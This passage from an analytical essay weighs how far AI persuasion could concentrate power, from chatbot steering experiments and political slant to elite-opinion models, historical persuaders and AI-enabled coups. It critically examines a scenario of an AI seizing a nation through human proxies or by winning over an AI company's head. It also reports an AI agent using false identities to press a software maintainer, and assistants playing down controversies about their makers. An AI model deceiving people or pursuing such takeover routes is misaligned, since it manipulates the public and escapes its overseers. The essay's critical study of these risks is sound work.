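The openly persuasive chatbot won over about half of the people who would not have chosen a sponsored book using the search engine, a persuasion rate of about 50% (38.8 / 77.6). When it hid its intent, the rate was about 24%. Listing the sponsored books first made little difference by itself, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about them.

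The chatbot often succeeded by making the other books sound dull. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The tactics most strongly associated with success were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, though the researchers did not assign these tactics at random. A political assistant could similarly answer questions about one candidate in detail and questions about the other briefly and flatly. Fact-checking might not catch this, because every sentence could be true.

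Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. In the three persuasion groups, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points once people learned about the steering. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as genuine conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and roughly two-thirds of people gave theirs up for a dollar. Participants may not have cared much which book they got, which would have made them easy to steer.

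Most voters care more than that about who runs the country. The results probably apply best to contests where people have no settled preference and ask an assistant for help, such as elections for minor judges or obscure ballot measures. Even there, the experiment favoured the persuader. The chatbot chose which five books to show after each search, no rival argued for the others, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Each participant also used the chatbot only once, so the experiment can't show whether people would grow suspicious over months of such advice.

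Steering that fools most individuals may still be visible across a large population. When the chatbot's intent was concealed, 14.6% of participants reported some bias, but the published figures imply that about 12% did so with the search engine, so the number of complaints would reveal little. Their content would reveal more, because people who noticed bias in the concealed version named the right books 68% of the time, compared with 24% for the search engine. Anyone who collected such reports about a political assistant from many users could see which side those users thought it favored.

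### Political slant in everyday assistants

An AI assistant can influence people's political views even when nobody has told it to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports a Yale study in which AI summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' opinions. The summaries were accurate and the questions neutral, so readers had no false claims to detect and no reason to look for an agenda.

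In a small study, University of Washington researchers gave 299 Republicans and Democrats versions of ChatGPT, some of them deliberately given a political bias. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes one test on four obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, in which people's views moved in the direction of the bias after a few messages. The biased versions often worked by changing how they framed a topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025).

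*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also found that chatbots could shift attitudes by framing an issue in terms of political values. Among its 336 participants, moderates seemed easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes held them more firmly when the chatbot contradicted them. A slanted assistant might therefore influence undecided voters and make committed opponents more hostile, much as Russian television did in Ukraine.

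It is less clear how much political slant there is in the assistants people actually use. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that companies often don't publish their policies on political conversations, so researchers have to infer them from the answers. An assistant may also adapt its answers to what it knows about the user's politics, which an auditor using a single identity would miss. Slant can also vary with language. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study in which eight models generally favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian ones when questioned in Mandarin, even when the models came from American companies.

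A reputation for bias makes an assistant less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT changed fewer minds among people who had just read that its training data favoured the other party. So a company caught slanting its assistant towards one party would lose influence mainly over the other party's supporters, who are the people it most needed to convert.

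### Kunievsky's model of elites and public opinion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) uses a mathematical model to study what rulers would do with public opinion if changing it became cheap. The simplest version has one ruling elite and two possible policies. In each period, circumstances determine which policy the elite wants, and the elite can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it. Enacting it is worth H to the elite. The elite can change public support by x at a cost c(x), which rises faster than x, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

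Suppose that moving opinion by x costs c(x) = 10x², that H = 1, and that 70% of people support the policy the elite wants today. There is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next time. If it waits, it will have to move opinion by 20 points half the time, at an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. If it lowers support to about 63% now, it pays 0.044 immediately and has an even chance of paying 0.178 later, for an expected total of 0.133. So the elite saves money by weakening support for the policy it currently wants.

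Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull". He proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper. Polarisation here means only that the public is evenly divided, and the two halves need not be hostile to each other.

The second version has two elites who take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An even split is now risky for the ruler, because its successor can tip the balance at almost no cost. The ruler may prefer a majority so large that reversing it costs more than it is worth, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". Since the successor will pay at most H, the majority must exceed 50% by Δ, where

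c(Δ) = H, so that Δ = √(H/k) if c(x) = kx²

The table applies this to the two-period version of the model, with H = 1, both sets of circumstances equally likely and no discounting of the future. The last column shows how much support a policy must already have before the ruler gains by building the larger majority.

| Cost of persuasion (k) | Support that deters the successor | Support needed to make building it worthwhile |
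|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 25 | 70% | 56% |
| 10 | 82% | 59% |
| 4 | 100% | 65% |
| 2 | No level is enough | Never worthwhile |

Cheaper persuasion makes it harder to lock in a policy. Once the persuasion cost k falls below 4, the successor would overturn even unanimous support for it. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, rulers sometimes maintain large majorities when persuasion is expensive, but when it is cheap for both elites, neither can deter the other and opinion drifts to an even split.

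But Kunievsky assumes that both elites have the same persuasion costs, and a decisive advantage would require one of them to have a better persuader. Suppose the ruler's k is 4 and its successor's is 100. The ruler now needs only 60% support for a lock-in. Getting there from an even split costs 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, and the expected gain is 0.5. In this extension of the model, a ruler with exclusive access to the better technology can easily achieve a lock-in, but it fails once the successor gets the same technology.

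The model probably makes lock-in look easier than it is, because in the model opinion stays where the last ruler left it. In the debater experiments, most of the change in views disappeared within months. If support slipped from 60% to 52% before the successor took over, lock-in would fail. The elites in the model also alternate in power regardless of public opinion, so persuasion there can protect a policy but can't keep anyone in office.

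### Persuasion tools and ideologies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast AI 2027, argued in 2020 that persuasion tools could entrench ideologies long before anyone built a general AI. He meant systems that already existed in weak form, such as software that tests messages, algorithms that choose people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Progress in language models would improve all of them, and they could learn from millions of conversations much faster than earlier propagandists learned from their campaigns.

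He expected ideological movements to use these tools to convert outsiders and keep their own members loyal. If every movement had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But larger movements would have more money and data, which would give them better tools and help them grow further. This would probably leave fewer, stronger ideologies with fewer internal splits. People could gradually lose their influence over the future.

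Kokotajlo presented this as speculation. He thought progress would probably be gradual, defences would improve too, and the overall shift would not be huge. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than making AI systems pursue the right goals.

His argument about keeping members loyal fits the evidence better than his argument about converts, since propaganda has generally worked best on people who already agreed. The advantage of size looks weaker than he supposed. The reward model in *The Levers* needed about 56,000 conversations, which a medium-sized party could pay for, and it added only 2.3 points to open models. Ten times the data would not necessarily produce a much better persuader. A movement would have a stronger hold on its members if they all relied on its own assistant, because they might never ask a rival's.

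### Competitors, open models and company rules

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why attempts to correct it would fail. A company that slanted its assistant would face several such attempts. Competitors would have a commercial reason to publicise the slant, and users could compare answers from different assistants in seconds. But most people won't compare answers unless something makes them suspicious, just as the Beijing students ignored foreign news until someone paid them to read it.

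Open models are a useful safeguard, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded or secretly change its political slant. A campaign can use one if every major supplier refuses to help it. But open models do little to protect voters who keep using the assistant that came with their phone.

Developers have also adopted rules on persuasion and politics. *PowerBench* reports that Anthropic's 2026 policies forbid helping with illegitimate concentrations of power, and that OpenAI's forbid uses that erode civic participation. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), OpenAI also restricts disinformation and fake online engagement, and requires customers to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system. Such policies did not prevent the experiment which that paper analyses, in which University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts that posed as people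 on a Reddit forum for months. The experiment became public only when the researchers disclosed it.

These rules mostly restrict customers. Companies rely on promises of neutrality to limit their own influence. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) quotes Anthropic's aim that people "across the political spectrum" should see its assistant, Claude, as fair, and cites similar commitments from OpenAI and Meta. But the paper also found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. This may be an accident of training, but it shows that a general commitment to neutrality doesn't guarantee neutral answers about the company's own interests. A company can also change its promises at any time.

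### Disclosure and competition law

American law does little to reveal AI persuasion. In most states, campaigns don't have to tell voters that they are texting with an AI, as CBS News reported before the midterms. The European Union requires chatbots to identify themselves, and since October 2025 it has required political advertisements to say who paid for them. The advertising rules cover paid services, so they may not apply to a company that slants its own assistant for free. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Such harm would be hard to prove for a slight political bias.

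Whether disclosure works depends on what people learn from it. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop made no significant difference, but the warning tested by Orchinik and Rand roughly halved the effect of political persuasion. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people learned from the labels which books were sponsored but did not see the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch. Orchinik and Rand's warning was about the persuasion itself, and people resist more when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A law requiring companies to publish the political instructions they give their assistants would probably do more good than another label, though it would not reveal a bias that came from training.

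Competition law could help keep rival assistants available by blocking mergers and exclusive deals that would leave people with one source of advice, though it doesn't usually forbid a company from having political opinions. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and its Gemini assistant. The government had brought the case in October 2020, so the remedy took longer than a presidential term.

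## Could an actor win by persuading leaders and insiders?

An actor could win some contests by persuading a few leaders or insiders, because one person may be able to make a decision that would take thousands of converted voters to change at an election. There is hardly any evidence on whether AI can persuade such people. In the best-known historical cases, the persuader also relied on votes, armed supporters or a patron with a desperate need, so skill with words explains only part of the result. AI might also reduce the number of people someone has to persuade to seize power, which would make superior persuasion less important.

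### One minister or thousands of voters

In the earlier example, a candidate who was 0.2 points behind in a district with 300,000 voters needed about 7,500 AI conversations to win, even if every switch lasted. A company that wants a regulation dropped may have to convince only the minister responsible, and the effect only has to last until the minister signs.

A persuader's odds change when several people have to agree. Suppose a persuader has a 30% chance of winning over any given official. If a committee of nine decides by majority and its members decide independently, the persuader gets the five votes needed only about 10% of the time. With a 60% chance per person, the persuader would succeed 73% of the time. In this model, committees therefore protect well against a mediocre persuader but poorly against a very good one. Real members talk to each other, though, and one who sees through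 the argument can warn the other eight.

### The argument from human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which imagines an AI taking over a nation through human proxies, offers this route as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Its main argument has six premises:

1. Some people have taken control of a nation and kept it for life.
2. Their own ability helped them do it, so luck can't be the whole explanation.
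3. An AI could help people like this, backing many at once and concentrating on those who make progress.
4. Crises create openings, and an AI could wait for one or help to cause one.
5. Enough people would be willing to act for the AI or to follow its proxies.
6. A twentieth-century dictator's power would be enough for whatever the AI wanted to do next.

The first premise is true. To support the second, the essay points out that most dictators were unusually open about wanting power, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance. Since this trait is rare in the general population, the essay treats it as evidence that dictators' deliberate efforts brought them to power. But the trait would be common among dictators even if luck decided nearly everything, because people seldom gain that much power without seeking it.

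The third premise would make luck matter less, because an AI could afford a lot of failures. If each proxy has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But proxies can also get caught, and an investigation of one might lead to the AI behind them all. If each proxy has a chance s of success and a chance d of exposure, and a single exposure ends the whole project, then with n proxies the AI wins with probability

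(1 − d)^n − (1 − d − s)^n

The first term is the chance that no proxy gets caught. The second is the chance that none gets caught and none succeeds. The table uses s = 1%.

| Proxies | Chance of winning, no risk of exposure | Chance of winning, 2% risk of exposure each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 40 | 33% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.2% |

If each proxy has a 2% risk of being exposed, the AI does best with about 40 proxies and still loses 85% of the time. These numbers are invented, and exposing one proxy might not reveal the others. But backing more people helps only if one person's failure doesn't bring down the rest, and the essay gives no reason to expect that.

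Lenin's career illustrates the fourth premise. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar abdicated less than two months later, and the German government, which wanted Russia out of the war, let Lenin cross Germany by train. The essay argues that an AI could also fail for years until its chance came, and that AI itself may cause the crisis that creates this chance, such as mass unemployment. However, companies now replace their models within a year or two, so an AI that planned to wait would first have to escape its owner or ensure that its successors shared its goals.

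In response to the sixth premise, a reader asked what an AI would do with a nation if it still needed people to run the economy. The AI might be in much the same position as a chief executive who had persuaded everyone to live by the company's values. Another reader answered that the AI would convince people it was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace them, and then take over. For that to work, people would have to stay persuaded until the robots were built.

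The essay also proposes a shorter route, in which an AI wins over the head of a leading AI company instead of building a political career. The AI would need few other followers at first, because the company's models write software that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people. But the head of a company can't simply hand control of it to someone else. Directors, engineers, security staff, investors and governments can all object, and many of them could see what was going on.

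### The market for power

The essay answers a friend's objection that there is an efficient market for power. In a financial market, traders who spot an underpriced share buy it until it is no longer underpriced. Plenty of ambitious people are also looking for ways to gain power, so an easy one is unlikely to last long. People threatened by someone's rise can also investigate, form alliances, change the rules or copy the method. Political leaders have spent their careers among people who wanted to use them, so they are probably warier than someone paid £12 an hour to discuss British policy.

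Events at OpenAI in November 2023 show how fast such a reaction can be. Four of the board's six members used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Altman was back in his job after five days. An actor who wanted him permanently removed would have failed even after persuading the four directors needed to dismiss him.

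*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that something like this market has existed, but says it has failed against political geniuses in hard times. Revolutions are common, and some dictators have died in office. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Few of these attempts took place in established democracies, so they are better evidence that the market fails where institutions are weak than that it fails everywhere.

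Rivals can stop someone's rise only if they notice it, recognise it as a threat and have the means to act in time. A sudden rise would probably alarm them, but ten years of good advice from an AI assistant might not, particularly if they had come to rely on the same assistant. The objection therefore seems strongest against the portfolio of would-be dictators and weakest against a trusted adviser.

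### Great persuaders and forgotten ones

Scott Alexander has used history to argue that persuasion can go much further than most people assume. He was answering a sceptic who could imagine an AI as good at founding cults as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not much better. Alexander replied that anyone who treats the most extreme case on record as the limit has to justify it, since Socrates might have thought, by the same reasoning, that nothing could get much colder than Athens in winter.

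Alexander also thought the sceptic had picked the wrong record, because people stop calling someone a cult leader once he is successful enough. He ranked Hitler above Hubbard, because Hitler joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of a great power. He ranked Muhammad higher still, because Muhammad began by converting his family and died as the ruler of Arabia, though Alexander said he wasn't calling him evil or manipulative. People who repeat the argument sometimes add Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter Day Saint movement in 1830. Alexander had made the argument more briefly in his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, where he wrote that Hitler used his oratory and his understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent, and asked why a superintelligence should do worse.

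His point about limits is sound, and nobody knows the upper limit of individual persuasion. But the examples rank these men by how much power they or their followers gained, and persuasion was only one source of that power. Hitler took over most of a continent with tanks and aircraft. The tribes of Medina invited Muhammad partly to settle their feuds, he later led armies, and his successors conquered lands from two empires that had just fought each other for a quarter of a century. Smith convinced thousands of people, but the state of Missouri drove them out, and a mob killed him in 1844 while he was running for president.

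These are also the persuaders people remember. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people in interwar Europe had Hitler's gifts and ambition and five of them took power, as did five of the 100 million people who had neither. The gifted and ambitious would have been 10,000 times more likely to take power, with a chance of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 20 million, but 1,999 out of every 2,000 would still have failed. So Alexander could be right that exceptional persuaders have an enormous advantage, even if a sceptic is also right that any particular one will almost certainly fail.

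Nobody has counted the charismatic leaders who failed to gain power, but some are on record. Germany in the early 1920s had many wandering prophets, whom historians call the inflation saints. One of the best known, Ludwig Haeusser, drew crowds and devoted disciples, and his party won about 25,000 votes in the election of May 1924. It is impossible to say whether he was as gifted a persuader as Hitler, partly because nobody had much reason to study him closely.

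Hitler's record is a better comparison because the persuader is the same throughout. His attempted coup in 1923 collapsed within a day, and his party made its big gains only between 1928 and 1932. He may have become a somewhat better speaker in those years, and his party had become much better organised, but unemployment had also risen from under two million to more than five million.

Alexander anticipated the argument that circumstances explain Hitler's rise, and replied that racism and discontent have existed everywhere and always, while there has been only one Hitler. But mass unemployment, a recent defeat in war and a parliament unable to form a majority are less common. Italy had a similar crisis after the First World War, and in 1922 its king appointed Benito Mussolini prime minister although the Fascists had won only 35 of 535 seats. Germany's president made the same kind of appointment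 in 1933, so circumstances probably had a lot to do with both.

### How Hitler became chancellor

Hitler never won a majority in a free election. The Nazis became the largest party in July 1932, with 230 of 608 seats, but President Paul von Hindenburg refused Hitler's demand to be chancellor. In November the party lost two million votes and fell to 196 of 584 seats. It was short of money, and many observers thought it was in decline. Hitler became chancellor less than three months later, without another national election.

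Germany's constitution let the president choose the chancellor. Governments since 1930 had ruled mostly by presidential decree because none could rely on a parliamentary majority, so in practice only President Hindenburg had to agree to Hitler's appointment. Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor whom Hindenburg liked and trusted, did most to change his mind. Papen wanted to return to government and to bring down his successor, General Kurt von Schleicher. On 4 January 1933 Papen met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne, and over the following weeks they worked out a government with Hitler as chancellor and Papen as his deputy. As late as 26 January, Hindenburg told the army's commander that he had no intention of appointing Hitler. He appointed Hitler on 30 January, reassured that only three cabinet members would be Nazis.

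Hitler had gained bargaining power by persuading the public. He controlled about 400,000 stormtroopers and a third of the seats in parliament, and the conservatives did not have the votes to replace those seats. The previous month, an army study had concluded that soldiers might not be able to keep order if Nazis and communists rose up together. Hitler also spoke privately with Hindenburg's son Oskar on 22 January. Nobody recorded the conversation, and historians have suspected that he used promises or threats as well as argument.

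Hitler's appointment is strong evidence that a few people can matter more than the public, because he took office while he was losing votes. It is weaker evidence for the power of superior persuasion, because Papen did the decisive persuading. Papen was not considered an exceptional politician, and he succeeded because the president trusted him. An AI as eloquent as Hitler but without his parliamentary seats and stormtroopers would have had much less to offer Papen.

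Newspapers reported the Cologne meeting the next day, so Hitler's rival Schleicher had more than three weeks' warning. But he also lacked a majority, and Hindenburg refused to let him dissolve parliament and postpone new elections. Competition for power worked badly because the people best placed to stop Hitler, Papen above all, thought the deal favored them.

The conservatives expected to control Hitler. After an arsonist set fire to the parliament building in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of communists. In March, parliament met in a building crowded with stormtroopers and gave the government the power to make laws without it. Radio had begun to help the Nazis by then, but arrests and new laws kept their rivals from coming back.

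### Rasputin

Grigori Rasputin is closer to a case of pure persuasion, because he had no party, no soldiers and no office. He was a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man, and he met Tsar Nicholas II and his wife Alexandra in 1905. Their only son had haemophilia, and Alexandra came to believe that Rasputin's prayers could stop the boy's bleeding. No other adviser could offer her that, so he could influence her without being the most eloquent person at court.

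Rasputin's influence was greatest after Nicholas left to command the army in 1915. Alexandra took a larger part in government and passed on Rasputin's recommendations, and over the next year and a half Russia had four prime ministers and five interior ministers. Historians disagree about how many of these changes he caused. He failed on the most important question, when he begged Nicholas not to go to war in 1914.

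Some of the dealings around him were bargaining, as people who wanted jobs or contracts paid for his help. His advice was valuable because the country was an autocracy. If ministers had answered to parliament, the trust of one family would have been worth much less.

In December 1916 a group that included a prince, a grand duke and a right-wing member of parliament murdered Rasputin, hoping to save the monarchy from his influence. This fits the market objection, because other people at the top saw an unexplained rise and removed the man responsible. But they took eleven years to do it, and the monarchy fell about ten weeks later. Rasputin left no lasting control for anyone to inherit. An AI adviser's influence might likewise last only as long as the leader who depends on it stays convinced and in power.

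### Attachment to AI

People become attached to AI systems, and this attachment can have real-world effects. *AI Deception* (2023) distinguishes soft power, which works through appeal and prestige, from hard power, which works through coercion. It suggests that AI might gain soft power through, for example, artificial girlfriends and boyfriends and AI-led religions.

The clearest real case so far is the campaign to keep GPT-4o, in which users' attachment to a chatbot changed a decision at a leading AI company. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, and users protested that they had lost a friend or a source of comfort. Within days, the company restored access for paying subscribers.

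The first protest did not keep GPT-4o available for long. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protest probably worked at first partly because the protesters could cancel their subscriptions, which is closer to bargaining than to persuasion. No one has shown that GPT-4o's behaviour was aimed at recruiting defenders. People also campaign to save television programmes, so a campaign to save a model does not by itself show that the model was seeking power.

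*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on more extreme cases for its fifth premise. Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots and wrecked their lives acting on them, with nothing to gain. The essay concludes that a superintelligence could easily find vast numbers of people to do what it wants. These cases show that AI can strongly influence some people, but someone who has lost a job and the trust of friends is not much use as a proxy in a struggle for power.

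One reader of the essay imagined something more useful, a likeable AI that isn't especially clever but brings together a few talented people who would otherwise never have cooperated. If each of them trusted the AI, they could trust one another through it. But the reader noted that the people with the most useful skills, such as engineers and security experts, seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to an AI. That is only an impression, and it may reflect the style of current chatbots more than any lasting resistance.

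### Pressure on insiders

Insiders can be little-known people, such as software maintainers. They look after programs that other people's systems depend on, so convincing one of them could matter far more than convincing an ordinary user. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to press a maintainer, who refused. The attempt is a worrying sign of what AI systems will try, but one failure against one person is little evidence of how persuasive they are.

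Persuading an insider has worked in at least one attack on widely used software. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a small program used in many Linux systems, while other accounts, probably also false, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually shared control, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer outside the project, found it within weeks while investigating why logging in to a remote computer took about half a second longer than it should. Most systems had not yet installed the new version.

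Unlike a volunteer who works alone, a head of government has officials who check claims, colleagues who want the leader's job and opponents who will publicise a mistake. These people may give bad advice, but they make it hard for any one persuader to be the only voice the leader hears.

AI can write messages that legislators' offices answer. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by the language model GPT-3. The offices answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of the AI's, though a reply does not mean that a legislator will change a vote. Some leaders now consult AI themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion, and was criticized for it. Nobody has published an experiment showing whether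 such conversations change what leaders decide.

### Seizing power with fewer supporters

Research on AI-enabled coups suggests that an actor might be able to win without persuading many people. In *46*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Filan (2025) interviewed Tom Davidson, who wrote a report on such coups with two colleagues. Davidson starts with coups without AI, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side and to end up with the winners, so a minority can prevail if everyone else believes it already has.

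A simple calculation shows why expectations can matter more than loyalty. Let q be the chance an officer gives the coup of succeeding, W the value of being on the winning side, L the cost of being on the losing side, and D how much the officer dislikes the coup. Backing it is worth qW − (1 − q)L − D, and resisting it is worth (1 − q)W − qL. The officer backs the coup if

q > 1/2 + D / (2(W + L))

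Suppose that being on the winning side rather than the losing side is worth 10 points to an officer, and that the officer's dislike of backing a coup counts for 2 points against it. The officer will still back the coup if it seems more than 60% likely to succeed. A plotter can therefore win over officers by convincing them that the coup is likely to succeed, without changing their values. Persuading insiders probably has its largest effect in this setting, though the officers are partly responding to fear, and false claims of support lose credibility as soon as a few units visibly resist.

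Davidson thinks AI could remove much of this need for support. A leader who tries to dismantle checks and balances today depends on officials, police and soldiers, some of whom will refuse to do things they consider wrong. To keep their support, the leader needs an ideology and plausible justifications. AI systems that simply followed orders would need neither. In the extreme case, a president could use robot soldiers to clear away protesters without needing any human to obey the order. Davidson adds that a minority of loyal machines could be enough if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

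*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also contrasts traditional coups, which require many conspirators, with an AI-enabled coup that a small group could carry out. In its hypothetical scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers at an AI company have unrestricted access to its newest system and begin to use it for themselves. AI might also make power easier to keep. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that regimes struggle to get permanent loyalty from their supporters, and argues that it would be much easier to get from AI.

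On this view, the advantage comes from controlling machines that do the work, so even a mediocre speaker could have it. It also depends on abilities that AI doesn't yet have, since no country has robots that could replace its soldiers or AI that could replace most of its officials. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand power back because so much of society stopped cooperating. A plotter still needs people's cooperation until machines can do their jobs.

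Persuasion would still matter before military AI was in place, because somebody has to decide whom it will obey. Davidson expects people to object if a president demands that it obey the president alone. In his scenario the president wins that argument with the help of supporters, a tense rivalry with China and a record of punishing critics. Davidson told Filan that exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist would be much less clearly sufficient by itself, and that its most obvious use would be helping to install loyal systems. He had also come to think that AI might be good at political manoeuvring, partly because of studies showing how persuasive it was, but he expected skill at long-term strategy to come later because it is harder to train.
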